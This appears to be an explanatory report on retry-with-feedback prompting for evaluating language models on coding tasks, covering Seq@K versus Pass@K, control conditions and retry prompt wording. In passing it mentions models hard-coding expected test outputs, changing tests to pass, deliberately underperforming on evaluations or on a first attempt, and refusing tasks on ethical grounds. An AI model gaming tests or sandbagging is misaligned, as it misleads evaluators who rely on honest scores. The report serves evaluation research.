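# Retry-with-feedback prompting: giving a language model a score and a second attempt on coding tasks

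## What retry with feedback is and why evaluators use it

Retry with feedback is a way of testing what a language model can do on coding tasks. The model writes a program, and a set of tests checks it. If the program fails, the model gets it back with feedback on how it did, and writes another. Programmers use the same loop to get working code. Evaluators use it to find out how capable or dangerous a model is, because a single attempt can miss ability that a second attempt brings out.

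Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, give a small example. The task is to translate a C++ function into Python. The function counts the zeroes at the end of a factorial, so for 9 it should return 1, because 9! is 362,880. The first Python version returns 1.8. It divides 9 by 5 with Python's ordinary division sign, which keeps the fraction, whereas C++ drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. The next message to the model contains the failed test, the wrong result and a request to correct the translation. The second version uses Python's whole-number division and returns 1. (Chen and colleagues wrote this exchange into the prompt as a demonstration for models to imitate, so it is tidier than a real run need be.)

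The prompt is the text the model receives, which here includes the C++ function, the failed Python version and the report of the failure. The check that caught the mistake is a unit test, a single call to the function with a known correct result. The verifier is the whole procedure that decides whether a program passes. It produces the score, or reward, which may be pass/fail or the fraction of tests passed. An attempt is one complete program submitted for grading. Binary feedback tells the model only that its attempt failed, while test-detail feedback includes particulars such as the 1.8.

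A language model only produces text, so another program, called a scaffold, has to send the prompt, run the code and paste the results into the next prompt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used a fairly simple scaffold in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave the model little more than a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers.

The scaffold also controls which test results the model sees. Each problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, comes with three tests. Chen and colleagues put one in the prompt (the visible test) and kept the other two for the final grading (the hidden tests). A program that fits only the visible test can still fail the hidden ones. The C++ translation task lacked this safeguard because all ten tests were visible.

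### Why a single score can fall short

Capability elicitation means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it so that a test shows what it can do, not only what it does by default. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and using scaffolds that guide it through successive revisions. Retry with feedback is a scaffold of this kind.

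When a default score is too low, the reasons are often mundane. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines list a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR calls such failures "spurious" and advises evaluators to fix them, or even to count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR offered these categories as informed guesses from experience and had not yet tested whether failures divide so neatly.

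Retrying doesn't separate them neatly either. In the factorial example, a model that knows how division works in both languages but overlooked the difference needs only a reminder. A model that never knew the difference might still get from 1.8 to 1 by trying another operator. In both cases the model passes on the second attempt and gets the same score.

Evaluators accept this ambiguity because underestimating a model is also risky. METR points out that people may steal a model or fine-tune it, that users of a widely deployed model will try many ways to get more out of it, and that a developer could have tweaked a model to fail the evaluation's tasks. A default score doesn't account for any of these cases. The underestimate could be large, since UK AISI cites research that equates the gains from elicitation with those from five to twenty times more training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026),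 an audit of academic AI evaluations, therefore treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up as a claim about a testing configuration.

Another argument for retries is that people work this way. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for the standard agent in the institute's evaluation software Inspect, justifies multiple attempts by comparing the agent to an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs the tests after each one. The software allows one attempt unless the evaluator asks for more. UK AISI's *InterCode*, a set of hacking puzzles that runs on the same software, allows three incorrect submissions by default. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further and call proposal, feedback and revision the dominant pattern of agent use today. They designed their metric, the share of tasks solved within K successive attempts with feedback after each failure,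 to measure performance in that loop.

### Three methods from 2023

The protocol grew out of methods for improving a model's answers rather than evaluating the model. Three of these methods appeared in 2023, and they differ mainly in the feedback they give the model.

In Self-Refine, the model answers, writes feedback on its own answer, and uses that feedback to revise it, with no further training. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, this improved the quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's output on several tasks, including text generation.

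In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong after a failed trial, and the scaffold stores the reflection and adds it to the next prompt. To decide whether a trial had failed, Reflexion compared the answer with the correct one on question-answering tasks and ran unit tests that the model had written itself on coding tasks. It solved 91 percent of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, compared with 80 percent for plain GPT-4. The written reflection seems to have mattered. On fifty hard problems in Rust, the full method solved 68 percent, while running the tests without the reflection solved 60 percent, the same as the plain model. However, the sample is small, and the difference is only four problems.

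Self-Debugging, a method from Chen and colleagues, gives the model the results of running its code, optionally with the model's own line-by-line explanation of the program. It improved accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on benchmarks with unit tests. On MBPP, with one test visible, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 80.6 percent after it received the test results.

### Self-correction, training and self-testing

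Self-Refine is an example of self-correction, in which the model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. Retry with feedback always adds outside information, if only the fact that the attempt failed. Knowing this helps the model considerably. When Chen and colleagues had models judge their own programs without running the code, GPT-3.5 scored 89.1 percent on the translation task both before and after the review, because it was overconfident in its first answer. GPT-4 gained about three points on MBPP. Codex, an older OpenAI coding model, lost almost four points on MBPP when given only the simplest kind of self-generated feedback.

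Shinn and colleagues saw a similar loss. On the same fifty Rust problems, GPT-4's score fell from 60 to 52 percent when it reflected without any tests. They attribute the drop to the agent being unable to tell when a program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits. A retry protocol with a verifier prevents this because it stops at the first passing answer and reopens only failed ones. These models are old, but Yen and colleagues cite similar results from RefineBench, a 2025 benchmark, where self-refinement helped little but frontier models came close to a perfect score with targeted feedback.

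Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with retrying because the two share a vocabulary and sometimes use the same tests. In reinforcement learning, a training program uses the score to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, counts the results of executing code among the standard sources of reward for such training. The change persists after training ends and can affect tasks the model has never seen. A retry leaves the weights unchanged and only puts the score in the prompt, so the score has no effect after the scaffold clears the prompt.

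Researchers often describe improvement over repeated attempts as "in-context reinforcement learning", and Shinn and colleagues called their method "verbal reinforcement learning". These names suggest that the model favours what scored well and drops what scored badly. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by showing models their earlier attempts with true, inverted, random or no scores. Performance improved by nearly the same amount in every condition, so the word "reward" in a retry prompt is not evidence that anything like reinforcement is happening.

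The third related method is to have an agent test its own code before submitting it. A model with access to a command line can write tests, run them and fix what breaks. It gets information from running the code but none from the grader. Reflexion works this way on coding tasks, which is why Shinn and colleagues could report its 91 percent as a single-attempt score.

Reflexion relies on tests the model writes itself, and those tests can be wrong. On HumanEval, about 1 percent of the programs that passed the model's tests were incorrect. The figure was 16 percent on the Python version of MBPP, where Reflexion scored 77 percent, slightly below plain GPT-4's 80. When the feedback comes from the grader instead, a program that passes the check also passes the task, at least when the same tests decide both.

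Many current evaluations put a tool-use loop inside a retry loop. In Inspect's standard agent, the model can call tools as often as its limits allow until it submits an answer with a special tool. The scorer runs only after that, and only a wrong submission uses up an attempt. If the model has already tested its program thoroughly, a retry can add only information from the grader that the model's own tests did not reveal.

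### Which part of the feedback does the work

A retry gives the model several things at once: another attempt, the information that the first one failed, its earlier program, and possibly details of what went wrong. The translation results of Chen and colleagues give a first indication of how much the effects of these can differ. The table shows the percentage of 560 problems solved.

| Condition | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
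| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First program only | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 |
| One fresh attempt after a failure | 84.5 | 91.3 | 80.0 |
| Retry with binary feedback | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 |
| Retry with test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 |
| Retry with test results and the model's explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

Codex got most of its gain from being told only that its translation was wrong. GPT-4 gained very little from that feedback, hardly more than from a fresh attempt, but then gained eight points when it was given the test results. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well with a fresh attempt as with any feedback.

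Two differences confound the comparison between fresh attempts and retries. A fresh attempt allowed one more program, while retries could run to ten rounds, though most successful ones ended within three. Every retry also included the earlier program, so the table cannot separate the effect of seeing that program from the effect of the verdict.

Occasionally a single run shows why a retry succeeded. Yen and colleagues recorded one in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had to write a function that checks several bank accounts for a negative balance. The tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the task never mentioned that name, and Sonnet's first program failed because it used another. The error message in the feedback showed the failed call, so Sonnet renamed its function, left the logic unchanged, and passed. Yen and colleagues excluded the task from their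 main coding comparisons as defective. In most successful retries, it is harder to tell whether the extra try, the score, the earlier answer or the error message made the difference.

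## How the retry loop runs and how its score is computed

These influences enter the loop at different steps, so telling them apart requires an exact description of it. Yen and colleagues define the loop for a single task and a limit of K attempts:

1. Begin with the task and an empty history.
2. Put the task and the history into the prompt, and sample one complete answer from the model.
3. Run the verifier on the answer. If the answer passes, stop and record a success.
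4. If it fails and this was attempt K, stop and record a failure.
5. Otherwise, add the answer and the feedback on it to the history, and go back to step 2.

By default the history keeps everything, so the prompt for the fourth attempt includes the three failed programs and the feedback on each. If step 5 added nothing to the history, every attempt would start from the same prompt and the loop would be plain repeated sampling.

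In this version, a single verifier both ends the loop and grades the program. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) uses separate tests for each. The loop ends when a program passes the visible tests or the model runs out of turns, and hidden tests then grade the last program. If that program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, it counts as a failure and the model gets no further attempt.

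### Pass@K and Seq@K

Pass@K is the score for repeated sampling. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate the result from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval, draw n attempts per task, where n is at least K, count the c correct ones, and compute

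Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of K attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 3 of them correct, and K = 2, there are 45 possible pairs. The 7 failures form 21 of those pairs, so Pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.533.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 straight into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which is too low on average. Squaring 0.7 amounts to drawing twice from the same ten attempts and sometimes getting the same failure both times, whereas a real pair consists of two different attempts. Counting groups of K different attempts avoids this bias. Any given group fails completely with probability (1 − p)^K, and averaging over many groups keeps that expectation while reducing noise. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 200 attempts per task for this reason.

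Seq@K applies the same success criterion to the retry loop. In the notation of Yen and colleagues, slightly simplified, x is the task, Yₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, Hₜ₋₁ is the history before that attempt, and V is 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. Both metrics are the average over all tasks of

E[max V(Yₜ)], for t from 1 to K

that is, the probability that at least one of the K answers passes. Under Pass@K, the model draws every Yₜ given x alone. Under Seq@K, it draws Yₜ given x and Hₜ₋₁.

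For a single task, the difference comes down to one set of numbers. Let qₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Then

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) … (1 − q_K)

If the history has no effect, every q equals p and the two metrics are equal. Useful feedback raises the q's above p. The q's can also fall below p, for instance when a model keeps patching a program it should have thrown away.

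Seq@K has no equivalent of the counting formula, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. An evaluator can't regroup attempts afterward and has to repeat whole runs to reduce noise. A single run of five attempts still gives Seq@1 through Seq@5, because the evaluator can ignore the later attempts. Yen and colleagues calculated Seq@3 and Seq@4 this way, but they note that their prompts announced five attempts and that a model told it has only three might behave differently.

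### The design of the Seq@K study

Yen and colleagues used 471 runs of 16 models across seven benchmark variants. Two are coding benchmarks, MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, in which the model writes a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. The other five cover instruction following (AdvancedIF), reasoning from domain knowledge and from systems of rules (two parts of CLBench), health questions (HealthBench) and research tasks (ResearchRubrics). The verifier for the coding benchmarks is a set of unit tests. For the other five, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, so what counts as a pass is partly a choice. On HealthBench, for example, an answer passes only if it has a normalised score of at least 0.75 and meets some safety conditions.

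Ten models ran on AdvancedIF but only four on each coding benchmark: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 Coder Flash. The two coding benchmarks still account for 220 of the 471 runs. The main coding comparisons allow five attempts, repeat each run three times and use 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. Yen and colleagues started with 50 tasks from each benchmark and dropped 15 that had the same naming fault as the bank-account task.

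After a failure, the model received binary feedback, the grader's own output, or a critique written by a language model. The critic could see the grading criteria in some runs but not in others. The coding comparisons use only binary feedback and the grader's output, which for coding is test-detail feedback.

A Seq@K score means little without knowing what kind of feedback the model received. On MBPP Pro, Sonnet 4.6 had a Seq@5 of 80.7 percent with binary feedback and 98.5 percent with test details, compared with a Pass@5 of 63.7 percent.

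### First, final and best attempts

Suppose a model fails on its first attempt, passes on its second, then revises its program and fails on its third. Its first and final attempts score 0, and its best attempt scores 1. An evaluator could report any of these scores as the result of a three-attempt protocol.

The first-attempt score is the ordinary single-attempt score. The final-attempt score grades the model's last answer. The best-attempt score counts a task as solved if any attempt passed, which is how both Pass@K and Seq@K work. In the loop described above, the final and best scores always agree, because the loop stops at the first passing attempt and no later attempt can replace it. The two scores can differ if the loop continues after a passing attempt, or if it uses different tests to decide when to stop than to grade the answer.

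Jain and colleagues score the final attempt on hidden tests. With up to three turns, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without extra training rose from 52.1 to 58.9 percent on MBPP but only from 59.8 to 60.4 percent on HumanEval. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training models to use feedback, also grades the final program on hidden tests. It separately uses the first-attempt score to check that the training hasn't damaged the model's direct answers.

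Best-attempt scores can be much higher than first-attempt scores even without feedback. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that on tau2-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, counting success in any of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. Huang therefore treats the stopping rule as part of what a benchmark score measures, along with the model, the prompts and the tools. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, runs each agent five times per task and reports the mean score, the best score, the number of tasks with at least one perfect run and the number with five perfect runs.

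The name of a score is not a reliable guide to how it was computed. For example, Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, uses "pass@1" for the share of tasks solved within eight retries, which is a best-attempt score in this report's terms.

### Stopping at the first success

A best-attempt score can't go down as K grows, because a task that has passed stays passed. Seq@5 will therefore be at least as high as Seq@1 in any run, even if the feedback is useless. This depends on a verifier that ends the loop when an attempt passes, which a person using the model may not have.

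Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe Pass@K as the score of the best of K answers, as chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests. Someone using code completion in an editor has no such oracle and wants one suggestion. On HumanEval, a version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the unit tests were used to pick the best of 100. When the model's own average confidence in each program was used instead, the score was 44.5 percent, 33 points lower than with the tests.

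Stopping also protects right answers from the kind of harmful edits that Shinn and colleagues saw. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction with and without the correct answers as a stopping rule. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent when the loop stopped at a correct answer. When the model decided whether to keep its answer, the score fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, the score rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with the stopping rule and fell to 41.8 percent without it. The stopping rule makes guessing much easier on multiple-choice questions, because every rejected answer leaves fewer options.

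More recently, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found similar results when people and models answered multiple-choice maths questions and then reconsidered without being told whether they were right. The human average rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent, while GPT-4o fell from 80.1 to 78.7 and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8 to 95.3. When told which answers were wrong, some models corrected more of them than a random reshuffle of the answers would have, and others corrected fewer.

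A stopping verifier is realistic for some uses but not others. A programmer with a good test suite has one, and so does someone writing an exploit, who can run it to see whether it works. For them, a best-attempt score fairly measures what they can get out of the model. The score is too generous for someone who asks for a program and can't check it.

### An example with 100 tasks

Even where stopping is realistic, part of the gain comes just from having another try. A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows how to separate out that part. The model always solves 40 of the tasks, solves each of another 30 half the time, and never solves the remaining 30 without help.

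With one attempt, the model solves 40 + 15 = 55 tasks on average. With two independent attempts at each of the 30 tasks it solves half the time, both attempts fail a quarter of the time. It therefore solves an average of 22.5 of those 30 tasks, for a total of 62.5.

Now suppose the model instead gets one retry with feedback on each of its 45 failures and repairs 20 of them. The score is 75 percent, 20 points above a single attempt. A second draw without feedback would have brought 7.5 of those points, which leaves 12.5 for the feedback. ("Feedback" here covers everything the retry adds to the prompt, including the earlier program.)

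Only 15 of the 45 failures are on tasks the model solves half the time, so at least 5 of the 20 repaired tasks are ones it never solves alone. Fresh attempts can't solve tasks of that kind, so Pass@K levels off at 70 percent as K grows.

Pass@K has to be computed for each task and then averaged, because tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the overall 55 percent chance of success, two independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.45², or 79.8 percent, and the retry's 75 percent would make feedback look harmful. The fair comparison for the retry is a fresh attempt at the same failed tasks, most of which are hard. The retry repaired 20 of 45 failures, or 44 percent. That is lower than the first attempt's 55 percent across all tasks, but a fresh attempt would have solved only 17 percent of the failures.

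*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) reports recovery@k, the share of initial failures that a model solves within k retries, separately from overall success. In the example, recovery@1 is 44 percent and overall success is 75 percent.

### Control conditions

The 12.5-point difference combines the effects of the earlier program, the score and the details of the failure. Separating these effects requires further conditions, each with the same number of attempts.

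| Condition | Earlier answer in the prompt | Score in the prompt | Details of the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh attempt | no | none | no |
| Earlier answer only | yes | none | no |
| False score | yes | wrong | no |
| True score | yes | correct | no |
| Full feedback | yes | correct | yes |

The difference in results between a fresh attempt and a retry where the model sees only its earlier answer is the effect of seeing that answer, which can be negative. Comparing retries with true and false scores tests whether the model uses the information in the score or merely reacts to being given one. Comparing full feedback with a true score alone shows how much the error messages help.

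Verma shows that the measured effect of feedback depends heavily on the control. On an extended version of MBPP, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8 percent after up to eight retries with test results, a gain of 12.2 points over no retry. But when eight fresh attempts replaced those retries, the model solved 74.9 percent, 6.1 points more than with feedback. Verma also ran a placebo condition, in which the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was incorrect. The model again solved 68.8 percent, so the test results added no measurable benefit for this small model.

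The condition with only the earlier answer is hard to keep free of feedback. If the loop retries only failures, the second request can reveal that the first answer was wrong. False scores are also hard to test when the verifier gives only pass or fail. Every answer in the history has failed, so the only possible false score is a pass, which makes no sense alongside a request to try again.

Kwon and colleagues avoided both problems by using the fraction of tests passed as the score and continuing whether or not an answer was correct. In the flipped condition, they reported a pass rate of 0.9 as 0.1. Each condition built up its own history, and because every answer depends on the ones before it, the histories soon diverged. This confounded the effect of the scores with the effect of the answers. To separate the two, they ran a second experiment in which they sampled five programs per task beforehand,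 put the same five into every prompt and changed only the scores. False scores made little difference in either experiment.

The feedback might instead help because it contains good general advice, whatever went wrong the first time. Aphale and Singh tested this with programs that control a simulated robot arm. They allowed five retries on each of 252 failed programs, and in their main conditions the model wrote each new program without seeing the failed one. Fresh attempts alone recovered 68.3 percent of the failures, while adding short instructions chosen to fit the type of failure recovered 85.3 percent. Instructions taken from other types of failure on the same task did just as well, at 86.1 percent, and so did one fixed set of instructions per task.

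General advice can go into the prompt from the start, so a fair comparison has to include a first prompt that contains it. Huang and colleagues found that this reversed the result on one task, which was to write text that includes a given list of concepts. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts, but lowered it from 81.8 to 75.1 with a clearer first prompt.

Small technical choices can also make a control ineffective. Verma found that when the model always picked its most likely next word, it returned the same program on every retry, so fresh attempts added nothing. Some randomness is necessary, and the right amount depends on K. Temperature is the setting that controls this randomness. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The wording of the prompt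 matters too. Aphale and Singh's original prompt mentioned a repair plan even in conditions that had none, and they rewrote it for their main experiment.

### Comparing conditions task by task

Benchmarks with feedback loops tend to be small, so chance differences between conditions can be as large as the effects under study. In Yen and colleagues' AdvancedIF runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43 percent on first attempts under Pass@K and 57 percent under Seq@K, although both conditions used the same 30 tasks and the model had not yet received any feedback.

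Verma and Aphale and Singh removed this source of noise by starting every condition from the same stored first attempts. A more general remedy is to pair the results by task, subtracting one condition's result from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. Tasks that both conditions solve or both fail contribute zero, so variation in difficulty largely cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing models, and it works equally well for comparing two protocols on one model.

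*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems, with models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable at the usual 5 percent level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

In the 100-task example, an evaluator can detect the effect of feedback only by pairing the results by task. The retry scores 75 percent and two independent attempts score 62.5 percent, a difference of 12.5 points. If the evaluator treats these scores as results from separate sets of tasks, the 95 percent interval around the difference is about ±12.7 points, which just includes zero. If both conditions start from the same first attempts and the evaluator pairs them by task, the interval shrinks to between ±6.5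 and ±10 points, depending on how many of the same tasks the two conditions repair, and it excludes zero throughout that range.

Yen and colleagues compute such an interval with the bootstrap, a common method. From a benchmark of 100 tasks, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps its results from every condition. The program computes the difference between the conditions, repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

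The program has to resample tasks rather than attempts. Three runs of five attempts on 45 tasks produce 675 programs but cover only 45 tasks, and another 45 might have been easier or harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* points out that an interval based on how much the total varies between repeated runs reflects only the agent's randomness on a fixed set of tasks.

A null result can also have an interval too wide to show that two methods are equivalent. In the robot experiment, instructions matched to the failure beat fresh attempts by 17.1 points, with an interval from 9.9 to 24.2. The difference between matched instructions and instructions from other types of failure was −0.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 4.8. Aphale and Singh do not call these two equivalent, since matching the instructions to the failure could still improve results by almost five points or worsen them by about six.

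## How the retry prompt is written

The conditions in these experiments differ mainly in the text the model receives, so the results depend on how that text is worded. A retry prompt usually has six parts: the task, a note on which attempt this is, the earlier answers, the feedback on them, an instruction for the next attempt, and the required output format. Designers vary nearly all of these parts and have tested few of their choices.

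### The whole history in one message

The coding prompt of Yen and colleagues has all six parts. It starts with the task and the output format, which is Python code with no explanation outside it, followed by the attempt note. On the first attempt, the note gives the total number of attempts and says that the model will get feedback and can revise its program if it fails. On later attempts, it gives the current attempt number and asks the model to "provide an improved answer". The earlier programs come next, in order, each between numbered tags and followed directly by its feedback. All of this goes to the model as a single user message.

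The feedback includes the instruction to revise. The binary version reads: "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." The test-detail version describes at most two failures. For each, it gives the call, the correct result and the program's result, or an error message if these are missing. Yen and colleagues cut each field at 300 characters. They then ask the model to fix the general logic and tell it, "Do not hard-code these cases."

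The warning is there because a model that has just seen the expected outputs could write a program that returns them. Yen and colleagues report no runs that test whether the warning works. The binary version leaves it out, so their comparison of the two kinds of feedback measures the combined effect of the test details and the warning. The warning is unlikely to explain much of the 18-point gap between Sonnet 4.6's two scores on MBPP Pro, but it could matter where the gap is small. Some of their other runs used a third version, which gives the model much less to copy because it lists the names and error types of up to three failed tests but leaves out the expected outputs.

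### Aider's second message

Aider is an open-source command-line tool for editing code with a language model, and its developers also run a benchmark. The current version, polyglot, has 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from Exercism, a website for practising programming. Aider (2024) ran seven models on all 697 Exercism exercises in these languages and kept the ones that at most three models solved. The older benchmark of 133 Python exercises had become too easy to separate the best models.

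The first message contains the exercise and asks the model to edit the supplied files. The model must keep the existing function names, because the tests call them, and may use only standard libraries. If any test fails, the scaffold sends a second message with the test errors and a short instruction. *Aider Polyglot*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI republishes the results, reproduces this instruction, which includes the sentence "The tests are correct, don't try and change them." In the older benchmark, described in Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, the instruction said only that the tests were correct. That benchmark also limited the errors to the first 50 lines, so that they would fit into the context window of smaller models.

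Telling the model that the tests are correct matters most when they conflict with the task description, as they did in the tasks that Yen and colleagues excluded for a naming fault. On the bank-account task, Qwen3 Coder Flash identified the mismatch as "a copy-paste error" on its fourth attempt but kept the wrong name. Aider's sentence would at least have made clear which name to use. But a model told to trust a faulty test may break a correct program to pass it. There seems to be no published comparison of results with and without Aider's sentence.

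Judging by Aider's own material, models get two attempts at each task in the published scores. Aider describes its older benchmark as giving the model two tries in total, the second after it has seen the failing test output, and the polyglot leaderboard lists pass rates for a first and second attempt but no third. Epoch AI's description is inconsistent. It gives the total as two, but later states that the model gets "up to 2 attempts to fix any test failures", which would make three. People who run the benchmark themselves can change the number with the `--tries` setting in Aider's repository, and the software reports a pass rate for each try.

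Aider's main score is the pass rate after the second attempt, which can be much higher than the rate after the first. It lists one pair of OpenAI models from April 2025 at 36.0 percent after the first attempt and 82.7 percent after the second.

### Inspect's attempts setting

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, leaves most of the retry prompt's wording to the evaluator. The task's main scorer checks each submission, and only a value of 1.0 counts as correct. The model gets one attempt by default. If the evaluator allows more, the model receives a user message after a wrong answer and can continue working as long as attempts remain.

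According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference page, the retry message in Inspect can be fixed text or the output of a function that receives the conversation so far and the scores. The same setting can therefore produce binary feedback, a numerical score or a full list of failed tests. Describing a protocol as "three attempts in Inspect" is incomplete because it omits which feedback the model received. The reference page doesn't include the default message, so evaluators who use the default should quote its wording in their report, taken from the version of Inspect they ran.

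Inspect adds the message to an ongoing conversation. The model can see its earlier submission and also the commands it ran beforehand and their output. In a long run, the evaluator can have the software summarise or remove old messages to save space, and an early attempt may then disappear from the model's view. (Yen and colleagues found that summarising earlier attempts made little difference on coding tasks but lowered scores on some others.)

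If the model stops without using a tool or submitting anything, it gets a separate message telling it to continue or, if it believes it has finished, to submit. This message contains no feedback, but its wording could still affect a retry experiment. When UK AISI changed the default agent for its InterCode hacking puzzles in April 2026, the corresponding message gained a one-sentence reminder to submit. UK AISI warns in the changelog that this "may bias models toward earlier submission", but gives no measurement of the effect. In an evaluation with three attempts, a model that submits too early wastes one of them.

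### The attempt count and the layout

Yen and colleagues tell the model how many attempts it has, but Inspect doesn't by default. The example agent in Inspect's manual gets three attempts at hacking puzzles. Neither its instructions nor UK AISI's standard assistant prompt mentions this limit, so the model can't tell whether a wrong submission will end the run.

If the prompt states the attempt limit, the model can plan around it. It might try a risky idea while it has attempts left and a safer one on the last. It might also put less effort into the first attempt, which would lower the first score and make the gain from retrying look larger.

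Nobody seems to have properly tested how the wording of the retry prompt affects scores, although some of Yen and colleagues' figures happen to be relevant. The first attempt in their retry condition differs from an independent attempt only in the attempt note. On AdvancedIF, the instruction-following benchmark, six of seven models scored higher with the note and the seventh scored the same. The average difference was five points. On HealthBench, however, three of six models scored lower with the note and only one scored higher.

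This is weak evidence in either direction because most of these scores are based on 30 tasks. When a model had several retry runs, Yen and colleagues also used the set-up with the highest final score, which favours runs that happened to start well.

Another version of the note leaves out the total. In two runs with a different note, Qwen3.6 Max made at least half of its overall gain on the first retry, compared with a fifth in another run. But the critic and the grader also differed, so these runs don't show whether the note caused the difference.

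The layout, a single message or separate turns, is another untested choice. A single message is easy to reproduce, and an experimenter can swap in other programs or scores for control conditions without rebuilding a conversation. Separate turns are closer to how people use chat models and, as in Inspect, preserve the work that led to each submission. Comparing Aider's results with those of Yen and colleagues wouldn't settle which layout is better, because the tasks, models and feedback also differ.

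### Scores, exploring and exploiting

Unlike a pass/fail verdict, a numerical score can show the model that its third attempt came closer than its second, provided the verifier gives partial credit. Kwon and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of whether this information helps in coding, and found that false scores worked nearly as well as true ones.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, rely on the number completely. After each answer, they add the answer and its score to the prompt, with the word "Reward" in front of the score, and give no other feedback. They combine this history with one of three instructions:

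- The exploration instruction asks for an answer "completely different for any steps from every single one of the previous attempts".
- The exploitation instruction asks the model to use the earlier attempts to "produce a response that can achieve higher rewards".
- The combined instruction describes both options and has the model pick one.

The exploration instruction is meant to stop the model from repeating itself, and the exploitation instruction is meant to make it build on what has worked. Song and colleagues tried alternating between these two instructions and, separately, always using the combined one.

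They tested both on the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the scores in the prompt were its own estimates of how promising each step was. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent with alternating, 84 percent with the combined instruction and 49 percent with independent attempts.

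The instructions may have contributed little to this. When Song and colleagues used only the exploitation instruction, the model did about as well as when they alternated it with the exploration instruction. The model did much worse with only the exploration instruction, but they had also removed the scores in that condition, so the drop could come from the missing scores, the instruction or both.

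None of their benchmarks involved writing code. In a coding loop that scores programs as pass or fail and stops at the first success, every earlier program has the same failing score, so the model has no high-scoring answer to exploit. The exploitation instruction then amounts to asking for a better program. It makes more sense when the score is the fraction of tests passed. With either kind of score, an exploration instruction could help if a model keeps submitting the same program, but it could also lead the model to discard a program that needs only a small repair.

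### Asking for reasoning or a diagnosis first

Some methods prompt the model to reason about the problem before it writes code. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that adds a reasoning prompt only after a failure. The model first writes a program straight away. If the program fails the visible tests, the model gets the feedback and a reasoning prompt, which is different for each retry. The model therefore uses little compute on easy problems and saves the extra reasoning for those it fails at first.

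Another reason to wait is that reasoning prompts can make results worse. Zheng and colleagues found that the worst combination of prompts lowered Llama 3.1 70B's Pass@100 on programming contest problems by 5.4 points. They attribute such losses partly to poor plans, usually brute-force solutions that were too slow for the time limit.

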